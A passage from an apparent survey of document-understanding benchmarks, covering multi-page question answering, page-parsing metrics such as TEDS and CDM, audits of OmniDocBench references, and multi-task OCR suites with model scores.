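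ChartQAPro restores a little of this context by pairing some charts with a paragraph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.3 per cent on questions that came with a paragraph and 54.3 on the others. The extra text may have helped, but some of those questions are only about the paragraph and may be easier. The model also doesn't have to find the paragraph.

Benchmarks that present charts without their surrounding documents also cannot test whether a model follows a reference in the text to the correct figure, or notices that the text and the figure disagree. SynthDocBench places charts inside long documents, so a model has to find them before it can read them.

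## From one page to long documents

To answer a question about a forty-page report, a model has to fit the whole file into its input and find the evidence pages, which hold the information it needs. Sometimes it also has to combine facts from several pages. Benchmarks have tested these skills unevenly since 2020. Some use long documents but include almost no questions that require more than one page.

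### Why pages get scaled down

A multimodal language model processes its input as tokens, each standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image. Suppose a page at full size takes *t* tokens, a document has *n* pages, and the model accepts *B* tokens. If *nt* is larger than *B*, someone has to leave pages out or shrink them. The number of tokens is roughly proportional to a page's area, so fitting everything in means multiplying each page's width and height by

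$$s = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n\,t}}$$

In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen3.5 models used about 9,000 tokens for a question and five page images, or roughly 1,800 per page. At that rate, a limit of 128,000 tokens allows 71 pages. A 150-page document would need 270,000 tokens, so *s* would be 0.69 and ten-point type would shrink to about seven-point. Footnotes and axis labels, which are already smaller, would be the hardest to read.

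Developers often shrink pages well below the limit to save computation. When Ak and colleagues sent whole documents, they capped the longer side of each page at 1,024 pixels. A US letter page at their usual resolution is 1,584 pixels high, so it lost about 58 per cent of its pixels. Services can also limit the number of images. The one through which the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 100 images per request, so they merged the pages of longer documents into composite images.

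### The 2020 collection task: 20 questions about 14,362 forms

The first DocVQA competition included a second task that asked questions about a whole collection of documents. Mathew and colleagues used 14,362 one-page registration forms from political candidates, some typed and some handwritten, and asked 20 questions about them. One was "In which years did Anna M. Rivers run for the State senator office?" A system had to find two forms among the thousands and return 2016 and 2020. The contest ranked entries only on finding the right forms, and neither of the two teams that took part submitted any answers to the questions.

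*Document Collection Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Karatzas and Valveny, 2021) scores both the search and the answers. It scores the search by mean average precision. This measure takes the share of forms that are relevant among those ranked at or above each relevant form, then averages those shares. If a system ranks the two Rivers forms first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so it scores 0.75 on that question. The paper scores the answers, which are lists, with a version of ANLS that ignores order and penalises missing or extra items.

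"Document Collection Visual Question Answering" tested two ways of answering questions about a collection of forms. The first searched the OCR text for the question's nouns and numbers, then used BERT to copy answers from the forms it found. The second turned every form into a database record and ran a query that a person had written by hand. The two found forms about equally well, scoring 72.8 and 71.1 out of 100, but the database method scored 0.71 for its answers and the BERT method only 0.45. Given the correct forms, the database method rose to 0.85 and BERT to 0.58, so BERT had trouble reading the forms as well as finding them.

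Both approaches failed when asked whether a candidate had chosen the "full" reporting option. The correct answer was no, but BERT could only copy words from a form, and the database method answered yes whenever it found a matching record.

The test is too small to separate systems with similar scores, because only 12 of the 20 questions are in the test split and each is worth about 8 points. All the forms also share one template. The benchmark has no human score because a person would have had to check more than 14,000 forms for each question.

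### MP-DocVQA: old questions in longer files

*Hierarchical multimodal transformers for Multi-Page DocVQA* (Tito, Karatzas and Valveny, 2022) introduces MP-DocVQA, which adds to each DocVQA page the pages before and after it in the original document, up to a total of 20. It leaves out questions that the extra pages made ambiguous, such as those asking for "the page number". The resulting dataset has 46,176 questions, with an average of 8.3 pages each.

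Every answer is still on one page. The team had tried making annotators write questions that needed several pages, but the questions were very unnatural. In their experience, the information someone wants from a document is usually in one place.

They measured the effect of the extra pages by giving models either the answer page alone or the whole document. The scores are ANLS.

| Model | Tokens it can read | Answer page only | Whole document |
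|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 512 | 0.681 | 0.505 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 512 | 0.673 | 0.454 |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 0.618 | 0.529 |
| Hi-VT5 | 20,480 | 0.657 | 0.620 |

The average document has about 2,000 tokens of text, so T5 and LayoutLMv3 often received input that was cut off before the answer. This explains much of their shortfall.

The team's model, Hi-VT5, reads each page separately alongside the question and condenses it into ten summary tokens. It then answers from the summaries of all the pages. Summarising loses some detail, which is probably why Hi-VT5 does worse than T5 when both are given only the page containing the answer.

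Hi-VT5 also predicts which page holds the answer, and is right 79 per cent of the time. It answers some questions correctly while predicting the wrong page. Tito and colleagues attribute this to biases learned in training, but it could also happen when a document repeats the same name or date on several pages.

### SlideVQA: combining slides by design

*SlideVQA* (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to ask questions that require more than one page. It uses the first 20 slides from each of 2,619 presentations. Crowdworkers wrote 12,466 questions about single slides, and the team edited some of these to produce 2,018 more that require another slide. In one, they replaced "North" with "the region with 70% of journals", so the reader has to identify the region before answering the original question.

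By those counts, 13.9 per cent of the questions need more than one slide. *M-DocSum* (2025), which introduced a test of document summaries, puts the share at 12.9 per cent. The true share is probably lower than either figure, because a model can answer some edited questions without using every clue. For example, if the slide with the answer mentions only one region, a model can ignore the clue about journals. Tanaka and colleagues also acknowledge that people might not ask questions like these.

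Systems have to answer the question and list the slides they used. On the strictest measure, which requires both to match exactly, people scored 88.6 per cent and the team's model, M3D, scored 28.0. Giving M3D the correct slides raised its score only to 35.4, so most of its failures came from reading or reasoning, not from choosing the wrong slides.

### DUDE: mixed documents, missing answers and confidence

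DUDE's documents are short, averaging 5.7 pages, but unusually varied. Van Landeghem, Tito and colleagues (2023) gathered about 5,000 files from three public archives for *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation*. The files date from 1860 to 2022, include both scans and digital originals, and cover medicine, law, finance and technical subjects. Crowdworkers wrote most of the 41,541 questions, but linguists wrote most of the unanswerable ones.

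About 42 per cent of the questions have answers that can be copied from the document, 38 per cent have answers that must be composed or worked out, and 7 per cent have lists as answers. The other 13 per cent are unanswerable, such as a request for the value in an empty table cell. Some questions concern the document's structure, such as how many columns of text it has.

People scored 74.8 on the subset of questions used for detailed analysis, and the best model scored 48.1. The human score is low partly because ANLS gives no credit for a date written as "4-29-58" instead of "1958-04-29". On unanswerable questions, ChatGPT scored 77.5 after seeing four examples, close to the human score of 83.3. T5 scored 0 on these questions until it was trained on DUDE.

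DUDE also scores a model's confidence in its answers. This matters to companies that let software handle the easy documents and send the doubtful ones to staff. One measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

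Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. A group with an average confidence of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 60 per cent has a gap of 30 points. A second measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. It averages the error as the set of answers grows from only the most confident ones to all of them.

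When T5 could read 8,192 tokens instead of 512, its answers improved, but its confidence scores became a worse guide to when it needed help. Its ANLS rose from 37.4 to 41.8, while its calibration error rose from 10.8 to 17.3 and its risk-coverage score worsened from 41.1 to 49.5.

### Long input with short reasoning

The length of a benchmark's documents is a poor guide to how many pages its questions require. According to *M-DocSum*, only 2.1 per cent of DUDE's questions need more than one page. The last column below shows the score a model would get if it failed every question that requires combining pages and answered the rest correctly.

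| Benchmark | Average pages | Questions needing several pages | Score without combining pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-DocVQA | 8.3 | 0% | 100% |
| DUDE | 5.7 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| SlideVQA | 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 47.5 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

Van Landeghem and colleagues call the added pages in MP-DocVQA "mere distractors". They still test whether a model can find the right page, which is a large part of reading a long document. But a high score on MP-DocVQA or DUDE is no evidence that a model can compare a figure on page 4 with one on page 31.

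### MMLongBench-Doc: 135 documents and 1,082 questions

*MMLongBench-Doc* uses longer documents and requires longer reasoning. Its 135 documents include research and financial reports, academic papers, brochures and guides, all with at least 15 pages. The average is 47.5 pages but the median is 28, so a few very long files raise the average.

Ten of the paper's authors, all with doctorates or working towards one, wrote the questions and spent 60 to 90 minutes on each document. More than half the documents came from older datasets that already had questions. The team removed 46 per cent of those 425 questions and revised another 32 per cent because they were wrong, ambiguous, repetitive or answerable without the document.

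| Type of question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One evidence page | 494 | 45.7% |
| Several evidence pages | 365 | 33.7% |
| Unanswerable | 223 | 20.6% |

To find questions that didn't depend on the document, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the questions alone and removed the 94 it answered correctly. They then gave GPT-4o the documents as well and rechecked every question where its answer differed from the reference answer. This second check may have slightly favoured GPT-4o, since it would miss any wrong reference answer that GPT-4o also gave.

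The main experiment compared answering questions from page images with answering them from OCR text. GPT-4 Turbo answered from the text, and its vision counterpart, GPT-4V, answered from the images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | OCR text | Page images | Unanswerable questions, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 42.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo / GPT-4V | 27.6 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
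| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2 | 28.2 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.9 | 17.4 | 7.6 |

Gemini and Claude did better from text than from page images, even though the OCR program could not capture the information in charts and pictures. The comparison was not quite fair to Claude, because the team merged each document's pages into at most 20 images to stay within Claude's limit, which made the print smaller. Gemini received every page separately, so merging can't explain its smaller drop with images.

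The ten open models scored below 15 per cent when given the documents as images. A program that replied "not answerable" to every question would have scored 20.6 per cent, more than Claude or any of the open models, but its F1 would have been 0. Much of Gemini's accuracy also came from declining to answer. It scored 69.2 per cent on unanswerable questions but only 21.1 per cent on those with one evidence page.

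To separate finding the evidence from understanding it, the team gave three models only the evidence pages for 820 answerable questions. Gemini's score rose by more than 20 points, but only to about 40 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by about 10 points. Long input was therefore a serious problem for Gemini, but both models still failed on many questions when they didn't have to search for the evidence.

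### How the input changes the score

Two years later, some models no longer did better with text than with images. Ak and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MMLongBench-Doc with several kinds of input.

| Input | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain extracted text | 40.4 | 21,000 |
| All pages as images | 47.7 | 32,000 |
| Text with layout preserved | 48.0 | 27,000 |
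| PDF file, sent as images and text | 52.2 | 80,000 |
| Five pages chosen by a search program | 53.3 | 7,600 |
| Tools for choosing what to read | 62.5 | 20,000 |

Text with its layout preserved did about as well as images. But Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 55.9 per cent from images and only 39.0 per cent from layout-preserved text.

The best result came from letting Claude search the document and open individual pages, tables or figures. It usually needed only two such steps. Qwen3.5-9B scored lower with the same tools than when it was shown every page. Across the six setups in the table, Claude's score varied by 22 points.

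Good results on single pages are a poor guide to performance on long documents. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists two open models with almost equal scores on DocVQA, Qwen3-VL-235B with 96.5 and InternVL3-78B with 95.1. On MMLongBench-Doc, they scored 57.0 and 24.3.

### LongDocURL: understanding, reasoning and locating

*LongDocURL* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test with 2,325 questions about 396 documents. According to *VLD-RAG* (2026), the documents are up to 150 pages long and include books, manuals, project proposals and meeting minutes.

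The questions fall into three categories: understanding, reasoning and locating. Understanding questions require a model to find information through keywords or the document's structure. Reasoning questions require it to count, calculate, compare or summarise. Locating questions require it to relate different elements of a document, such as matching a described table to its section heading. This tests whether the model can follow a document's organisation, which it can often ignore when looking up a fact.

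Technical limits can dominate the results because the documents are so long. When Ak and colleagues sent Claude whole PDF files, its accuracy was 42.6 points lower on documents of 125 to 150 pages than on those of 50 to 75. Most of the drop came from requests that the service rejected, which scored 0. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.2 per cent from page images but 35.9 per cent from text, largely because the text runs failed outright on 895 questions. On the remaining questions, it did about as well from text as Claude.

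Some researchers avoid such failures by limiting the number of pages, but this makes the test easier. In *InSight-doc* (2026), Qwen3-VL scored 70.5 on LongDocURL with a page limit and 63.9 with every page included. Scores on MMLongBench-Doc changed much less. A published LongDocURL score is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the page limit.

### Faulty models or faulty references

In July 2025 the leading model on MMLongBench-Doc, GPT-4.1, scored 49.7 per cent. By August 2026 the best of the 19 models on the *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* scored 61.9 per cent, close to the 62.5 per cent that Ak and colleagues obtained by giving tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model dates from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 could probably do better.

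People scored 65.8 per cent, but on only 238 questions, so the margin of error is about 6 points and the best systems are roughly level with them. The human score is low for careful readers with the document in front of them, so some reference answers may be wrong.

During the original checks, the team found problems in 13.8 per cent of the questions and revised them. Annotators who checked one another's work agreed only moderately on which questions were faulty, with a kappa of 0.42. Two authors settled the disagreements, but with agreement that low, some errors probably survived.

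Faulty references can't explain all the lost credit, though. Ak and colleagues took three of their strongest systems and counted the best score any of them achieved on each question. The combined score was 75.6 per cent, 13 points higher than the best system alone. On those extra questions, at least one system produced the reference answer, so the reference was evidently attainable. These questions account for about a third of the credit the best system lost. The true share may be slightly lower, because three systems have more chances of a lucky guess than one, especially when the right response is that the document has no answer.

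*DocTrace* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the models are at fault. It took MMLongBench-Doc files of more than 60 pages and shortened them or added pages that contained no answers, keeping the questions the same. As the documents grew, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, another small open model, fell from 49.5 to 34.0 per cent. The reference answers had not changed, so the drop came from how the model handled the extra pages.

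DocTrace's own system, which maps the evidence before answering, held up better. It found the evidence for 70.6 per cent of questions in the shorter versions but 50.2 per cent in the longest. When it found the evidence, its answers were about equally accurate at every length.

At least a third of the missing credit therefore seems to be due to the systems. For the questions that all three of Ak and colleagues' systems missed, the published results don't show whether the questions were hard or the reference answers were wrong, so nobody knows how far below 100 per cent the highest achievable score is.

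## Converting whole pages to structured text

The answers to DocVQA's questions make up only about 5 per cent of the text on its pages, so a model can misread much of the rest without losing points. In parsing benchmarks, a model must convert the whole page into structured text instead of answering questions, so an error almost anywhere can lower the score. The output is usually Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists).

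Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *OmniDocBench*, say such text is mainly used to train language models and to supply the collections that retrieval systems search. In both cases, nobody knows in advance which facts on a page will matter.

Two transcriptions of a page can have the same content but different formatting, so they are harder to compare than two short answers. OmniDocBench, the most widely used parsing benchmark, therefore scores text, tables, formulas and reading order separately.

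### Text and reading order

OmniDocBench's scoring program first separates the tables and formulas from the rest of the model's output. It then pairs each remaining paragraph with one in the reference. Models often break paragraphs in different places from the reference, so if one reference paragraph appears as two in the output, the program joins neighbouring pieces as long as this brings the text closer to the reference. The text score is the average normalised edit distance between the matched paragraphs.

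Reading order has its own edit distance, measured over the sequence of paragraphs rather than characters. Suppose a page has two columns of three paragraphs, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. A model that alternates between the columns produces 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Restoring the correct order takes four edits, which are divided by the six paragraphs to give a distance of 0.67. The text score can still be perfect, because every paragraph is intact.

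The scoring program ignores headers, footers, page numbers, footnotes and captions, because models handle them in different ways. This is fairer to the models, but a model that drops an important footnote loses no points.

### Tables as trees

Tables need a score that takes account of rows and columns. The usual one is tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS), which *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced. TEDS treats a table in HTML, the code behind web pages, as a tree. The table branches into rows, and each row branches into cells. If *A* and *B* are two such trees and |*A*| is the number of nodes in *A*, then

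$$\text{TEDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Under the rules in *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Scientific Literature Parsing* (2021), adding or removing a row or cell counts as 1 edit. Changing the text in a cell counts as between 0 and 1, depending on the normalised edit distance between the old and new text.

Statistical tables often print an estimate with its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in brackets underneath:

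| | Model 1 |
|---|---|
| Price | 0.42 |
| | (0.05) |

This tree has 10 nodes: one table, three rows and six cells. Suppose a parser writes "0.42 (0.05)" in a single cell and leaves out the third row. Every value is correct, and a reader would understand the table. But the missing row and its two cells add 3 to the edit distance, and the longer text in the merged cell adds 7/11, so the TEDS is 0.64. If a parser keeps all three rows but misreads 0.42 as 0.24, the edit distance is only 0.5 and the TEDS is 0.95.

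A variant called TEDS-S ignores the text and compares only the structure, so it gives the correct but merged table 0.70 and the table with the wrong number a perfect 1. TEDS also counts the HTML tags that mark column headers, so two tables that look alike can score differently unless the scoring program removes the tags first (*PubTables-v2*, 2025).

This problem also occurs in real outputs. Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* describes a parser that kept every number in such a table but put each standard error in the same cell as its estimate. A newer benchmark, ParseBench-2, gave that output a score of zero.

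### Formulas as pictures

Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that allows several ways of writing the same thing. For example, "x^2" and "x^{2}" produce identical formulas, although an edit distance would treat them as different. Character detection matching (CDM) avoids this by comparing the printed results. *MORE* (2026), a multilingual parsing benchmark, describes the steps. The program turns both versions into images, matches their characters by position, and computes

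$$\text{CDM} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of matched characters, *FP* is the number of unmatched characters in the model's formula, and *FN* is the number of unmatched characters in the reference. If a model transcribes *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup> as *E* = *mc*<sup>3</sup>, four characters match and one character in each formula doesn't, so the score is 8/10. But a formula that the typesetting program can't process scores 0, even if the only fault is a missing bracket.

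A high average score can also hide many small errors. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the commercial service Mathpix had almost the same CDM scores, 86.8 and 86.6 per cent. But GPT-4o got every character right in 65.5 per cent of the formulas, while Mathpix did so in only 2.8 per cent, partly because Mathpix left out punctuation such as commas.

### Fox: reading a chosen part of the page

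Some benchmarks test whether a model can read one region of a page. *Focus Anywhere for Fine-grained Multi-page Document Understanding* (2024) introduced a model, Fox, and a benchmark of such tasks. In colour-guided OCR, a coloured mark shows the model which text to transcribe. In another kind of task, the model describes a figure within a page. Fox described a map in an academic paper as "global seismic hazards". These tasks test whether a model can connect an instruction to a place on the page, which a full transcription doesn't require. However, the Fox benchmark covers only two kinds of document, by Ouyang and colleagues' count, and does not score tables or formulas.

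### OmniDocBench: nine kinds of page

OmniDocBench began with more than 200,000 PDF files from web searches, a public web archive and internal collections. Ouyang and colleagues grouped pages by appearance and sampled 6,000 that looked different from one another. Annotators labelled each page's type, layout and language, and the team chose a balanced set of 981 pages.

OmniDocBench's annotations mark the regions of each page with boxes and label them using 19 categories, such as title, paragraph and table. They also record the reading order, link captions to their figures, and flag features such as merged cells or rotated text. The reference data includes the text itself, with formulas in LaTeX and tables in both HTML and LaTeX. Researchers can therefore test one skill at a time or compare results on, say, blurred and clean scans. GDI-Bench later reused OmniDocBench material for its graded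 questions.

For the first draft of these annotations, PaddleOCR transcribed the text, GPT-4o transcribed the tables, and other models handled the layout and formulas. Annotators then corrected the drafts, and three researchers reviewed formulas and tables that did not render correctly. Starting from drafts saved a great deal of typing, but people can easily overlook a plausible mistake in a draft.

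The early results differed greatly by page type. The table gives text edit distances, so lower is better. MinerU is a pipeline of specialised programs, while the other two are multimodal language models.

| Page type | MinerU | Qwen2-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.146 |
| Financial reports | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.348 |
| Books | 0.055 | 0.096 | 0.157 |
| Magazines | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.173 |
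| Textbooks | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.187 |
| Slides | 0.124 | 0.061 | 0.163 |
| Exam papers | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.281 |
| Newspapers | 0.171 | 0.676 | 0.751 |
| Handwritten notes | 0.984 | 0.168 | 0.607 |
| All pages | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.316 |

On OmniDocBench, MinerU was more accurate than Qwen2-VL on six of the nine page types, but Qwen2-VL had the better overall score because MinerU could hardly read handwriting. The language models had difficulty with newspapers, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to limits on image resolution and output length. MinerU instead cuts the page into regions and reads them one at a time. Ouyang and some of the same colleagues also helped develop later versions of MinerU, so the benchmark tests a system its own makers have worked on.

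### Scores above 90 per cent

OmniDocBench grew to 1,355 pages in version 1.5 and 1,651 in version 1.6, which includes the earlier 1,355, according to *P2TPO* (2026). The overall score also changed. In the original paper it was the average of four edit distances, one of them for reading order. Version 1.6 uses

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{100\,(1 - \text{text distance}) + \text{CDM} + \text{TEDS}}{3}$$

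with CDM and TEDS as percentages. As the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) points out, reading order is no longer included. A model could put every paragraph in the wrong place and keep its overall score, provided each paragraph stayed intact.

*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (October 2026) reported 96.96 for its own model, 96.91 for the next best, TeleOCR, and 96.74 for OvisOCR3. The leaders are all small models built for parsing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much more general model, scored 92.91, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.59. The top two are only 0.05 points apart, so slight errors in the reference annotations could decide which comes first.

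### An audit of the references

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (May 2026) reports an audit of version 1.5. The team set aside 6,023 of the 27,376 annotated blocks (paragraphs, tables, formulas and so on) because they don't affect the score. Two parsing models, MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then read each of the remaining 21,353 blocks. If both agreed with the reference, the team accepted the reference without further checks. People compared the remaining references with the original pages, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

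| Result | Blocks | Share of scored blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed with the reference | 8,685 | 40.7% |
| Reference confirmed correct | 10,088 | 47.2% |
| Reference confirmed wrong | 2,580 | 12.1% |

The true number of errors could be higher, because the method misses any mistake that both models also made. The references were produced partly with an older version of PaddleOCR, so shared mistakes are plausible.

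Most of the errors are small. Nearly three-quarters are substituted characters, as in "Submlsslon" for "Submission", which suggests the annotators missed errors in the software's drafts. Another quarter are "complex differences", such as a table that gives -0.154 where the page has -15.4%. This group also includes alternative ways of writing formulas, some of which might not matter to a reader.

An audit of OmniDocBench found errors in 9.42 per cent of all blocks, and the audit team argues that this makes the rankings unreliable because the leading models are only one or two points apart. But the error rate can't be compared directly with the gap in scores, since a long paragraph with one wrong letter counts as a faulty block. When the team rescored four models with corrected references, their order stayed the same for both text and tables. MinerU2.5-Pro's text distance fell from 0.037 to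 0.036 and its TEDS rose from 0.908 to 0.911, which would add less than 0.2 points to its overall score. The errors therefore matter for gaps of a few tenths of a point, but they don't explain why models score above 90.

OmniDocBench's makers do not appear to have replied publicly. When the audit team checked the latest release, 13 of the 2,580 errors had been fixed correctly and 98 per cent were unchanged.

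### PureDocBench: pages with source code

The audit team also built PureDocBench, a benchmark that doesn't require anyone to transcribe pages by hand. For each of 66 kinds of document, including invoices, medical records and contracts, a language model writes the code for a web page with text, tables and formulas. A browser turns the code into an image. A language model then helps to extract the reference from the same code, and people check the result. The extraction can still introduce errors, but anyone can check a doubtful reference against the code rather than a scan. The team can also generate new pages if models have trained on the old ones.

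Each of the 1,475 pages comes in three versions: a clean image, one with artificial damage such as fading or blur, and one that has passed through a camera, photocopier or messaging app. All three have the same reference. The table compares OmniDocBench 1.6 scores with results from an expanded PureDocBench test of 58 models. "Recaptured" means the camera, photocopier or messaging-app version, and the average covers all three versions.

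| Model | OmniDocBench 1.6 | Clean | Recaptured | PureDocBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.9 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.3 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.8 | 75.9 | 62.6 | 70.1 |
| Logics-Parsing-v2 | 93.3 | 76.4 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| OCRVerse | 88.6 | 73.2 | 63.7 | 69.4 |

TeleOCR and OvisOCR2 lead on both OmniDocBench and PureDocBench, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 falls from third on OmniDocBench to last on PureDocBench. OCRVerse trails it by almost 8 points on the first benchmark and beats it by 10 on the second. Image quality also changes the order. Among the 40 models in the original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 18th on clean pages and first on recaptured ones. General models lost an average of 8.5 points between the clean and recaptured versions, while multi-stage parsing systems lost 14.2. The best average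 score was 74.1 in May and 79.7 in the expanded test, where GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model, came first.

These low scores overstate how far parsing is from solved. PureDocBench's pages carry more than twice as much text as OmniDocBench's, and the team shrank them to about 1,024 pixels on the longer side before testing. The median page has 16 million pixels, so at A4 proportions shrinking it would remove about 95 per cent of them. Some of the errors probably come from print that became too small to read. Unlike OmniDocBench, PureDocBench also contains no real handwriting or historical scans.

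Still, some errors on PureDocBench would be serious in practice. Logics-Parsing-v2 changed an electrical limit of 15 nH to 15 mH, a millionfold difference that counts as a one-character error. MinerU2.5-Pro left out a whole block of student details from a laboratory report.

Much milder damage can also change a ranking. In November 2026, Reducto tilted pages from 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 degrees and tested eight parsers on them, including one it sells. The top-ranked parser changed on six of the benchmarks.

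### What a perfect transcription leaves untested

OmniDocBench removes pictures from the output before scoring, so a model can get full marks on an annual report without reading any of its charts. *ParseBench-2* (2026) tests charts as well as tables and weights errors by severity. Most current models score much lower on charts than on tables. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring general model, got 94.1 on tables and 74.1 on charts. GPT-6.1 terra got 92.2 and 46.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.8 and 33.3.

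Even transcribing every chart would not test whether a model can use what it has copied. A model could reproduce TAT-DQA's table of wireless costs perfectly and still add the wrong two numbers when asked for the total. Parsing also doesn't require a model to decide which facts are relevant or to recognise when a document doesn't answer a question. If the text of a report gives revenue as 52 million and a table gives it as 25 million, the correct transcription contains both figures, and the model gets the same score whether or not it could point out the contradiction.

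## Suites that test many tasks at once

People use document software for more than parsing and question answering. When each task had its own program, a receipt reader did not need to answer questions about charts. A multimodal language model can attempt all of these tasks from written instructions, so anyone choosing a model needs to know how well it does each one. Testing this with separate benchmarks takes a lot of work because each has its own format and scoring program.

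Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OCRBench v2* for testing tasks together to see whether a model performs consistently, and whether one that reads text well can also reason about it and locate it. Suites of this kind usually combine text recognition, extraction of fields such as dates and totals, question answering, and localisation (giving the position of text in an image). Most also publish an average score.

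### What an average over unlike tasks means

Suppose model A scores 90 on transcription and 30 on calculation, while model B scores 30 on transcription and 90 on calculation. Both average 60. For an archive whose work is 80 per cent transcription and 20 per cent calculation, the weighted scores are

$$A: 0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78 \qquad B: 0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 90 = 42$$

An accounting firm with the opposite needs would find B ahead by the same 36 points. The models are equally useful only to someone who needs both skills equally, and even then A would get most calculations wrong.

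A suite may average scores that have different units, such as the percentage of correct answers and the overlap between two boxes, although nobody has established that a point on one is equivalent to a point on the other. Tasks with equal weight can still differ in their influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 74 and 78 on transcription but anywhere from 0 to 80 on localisation, localisation will largely determine the order.

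### OCRBench: 1,000 questions from existing datasets

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models on a large collection of existing datasets, but this took a long time and some of the datasets contained wrong answers. They therefore assembled OCRBench, a smaller test of 1,000 questions, corrected the answers by hand and added acceptable alternatives. Its five parts cover reading words, answering questions about photographs that contain text, answering questions about documents, extracting fields, and transcribing handwritten formulas.

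A model earns one point for each answer that contains the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1,000. Google's Gemini came first with 659, and OpenAI's GPT-4V came second with 645. Gemini led because it did better at reading words, scoring 215 to GPT-4V's 167. GPT-4V scored higher on document questions and field extraction combined, 306 to 262, even though it refused to process 84 of the suite's images, so it would probably have been the better choice for processing invoices.

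Liu and colleagues also found that models relied heavily on guessing familiar words. One model read "Message" correctly but failed on "egaesMs". When the team shuffled the letters of ordinary words, the average accuracy of eight models fell by 57 points, while that of a specialised text reader fell by less than 5. This is a serious weakness for reading documents, which often contain part numbers and reference codes that a model can't guess from meaning.

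Scores on OCRBench rose quickly. A later version of the paper lists 852 for the small open model MiniCPM-V 2.6, and Fu and colleagues give the equivalent of 888 for Qwen2.5-VL. The suite's makers also acknowledged gaps in it, including multilingual documents and locating text.

SEED-Bench-2-Plus (2024) has about 2,300 questions on some 600 text-rich images from varied real-world settings. CC-OCR (2024) covers text recognition in many languages and the parsing of complex structures, including molecular formulas. CC-OCR V2 (2026) tests how lighting and other capture conditions affect results.

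### OCRBench v2: 23 tasks in eight groups

OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions, drawn mostly from 81 existing datasets and covering 31 kinds of scene or document. Fu and colleagues reviewed every question and corrected about 1 per cent. The biggest additions are tasks that require a model to locate text or produce structured output, such as an HTML table.

For localisation, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If *A* is the model's box and *B* is the reference box, then

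$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

A box that covers the right text plus an equal area of blank paper has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. On one task that required both an answer and its position, InternVL3-14B answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly, but its average IoU was only 12.9 per cent. The model evidently found the text well enough to read it but could not give its exact position.

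The English average weights the eight groups equally. On the official leaderboard, *ocrbench v2*, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the much smaller open model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-VL have nearly the same average, for very different reasons.

| Group | Examples of tasks | GPT-5 | Nemotron Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Reading words or whole pages | 69.3 | 62.9 |
| Referring | Giving the position of text | 28.2 | 61.3 |
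| Spotting | Giving both the wording and the position of text | 6.5 | 68.6 |
| Extraction | Finding the value of a named field | 90.1 | 88.2 |
| Parsing | Converting tables, charts and formulas | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| Calculation | Counting text and solving maths problems | 83.7 | 44.1 |
| Understanding | Classifying documents and answering direct questions | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning | Answering science questions and translating | 65.4 | 41.0 |
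| Average | | 55.5 | 56.4 |

Nemotron Nano is ahead only because of referring and spotting. Without those two groups, GPT-5 would average 68.3 and Nemotron Nano 53.6.

Even the spotting scores depend partly on how the prompt is written. Models learn different conventions for writing coordinates, and a capable model can score very poorly when the prompt uses an unfamiliar one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally scored 1.2 on spotting in the public English test, but it scored 51.6 after the team rewrote the prompt in the format the model had learned. That change alone would have raised its overall average from 46.7 to 53.0 and moved it from joint fourth to first among the 18 models in the paper's main comparison.

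### The private test set

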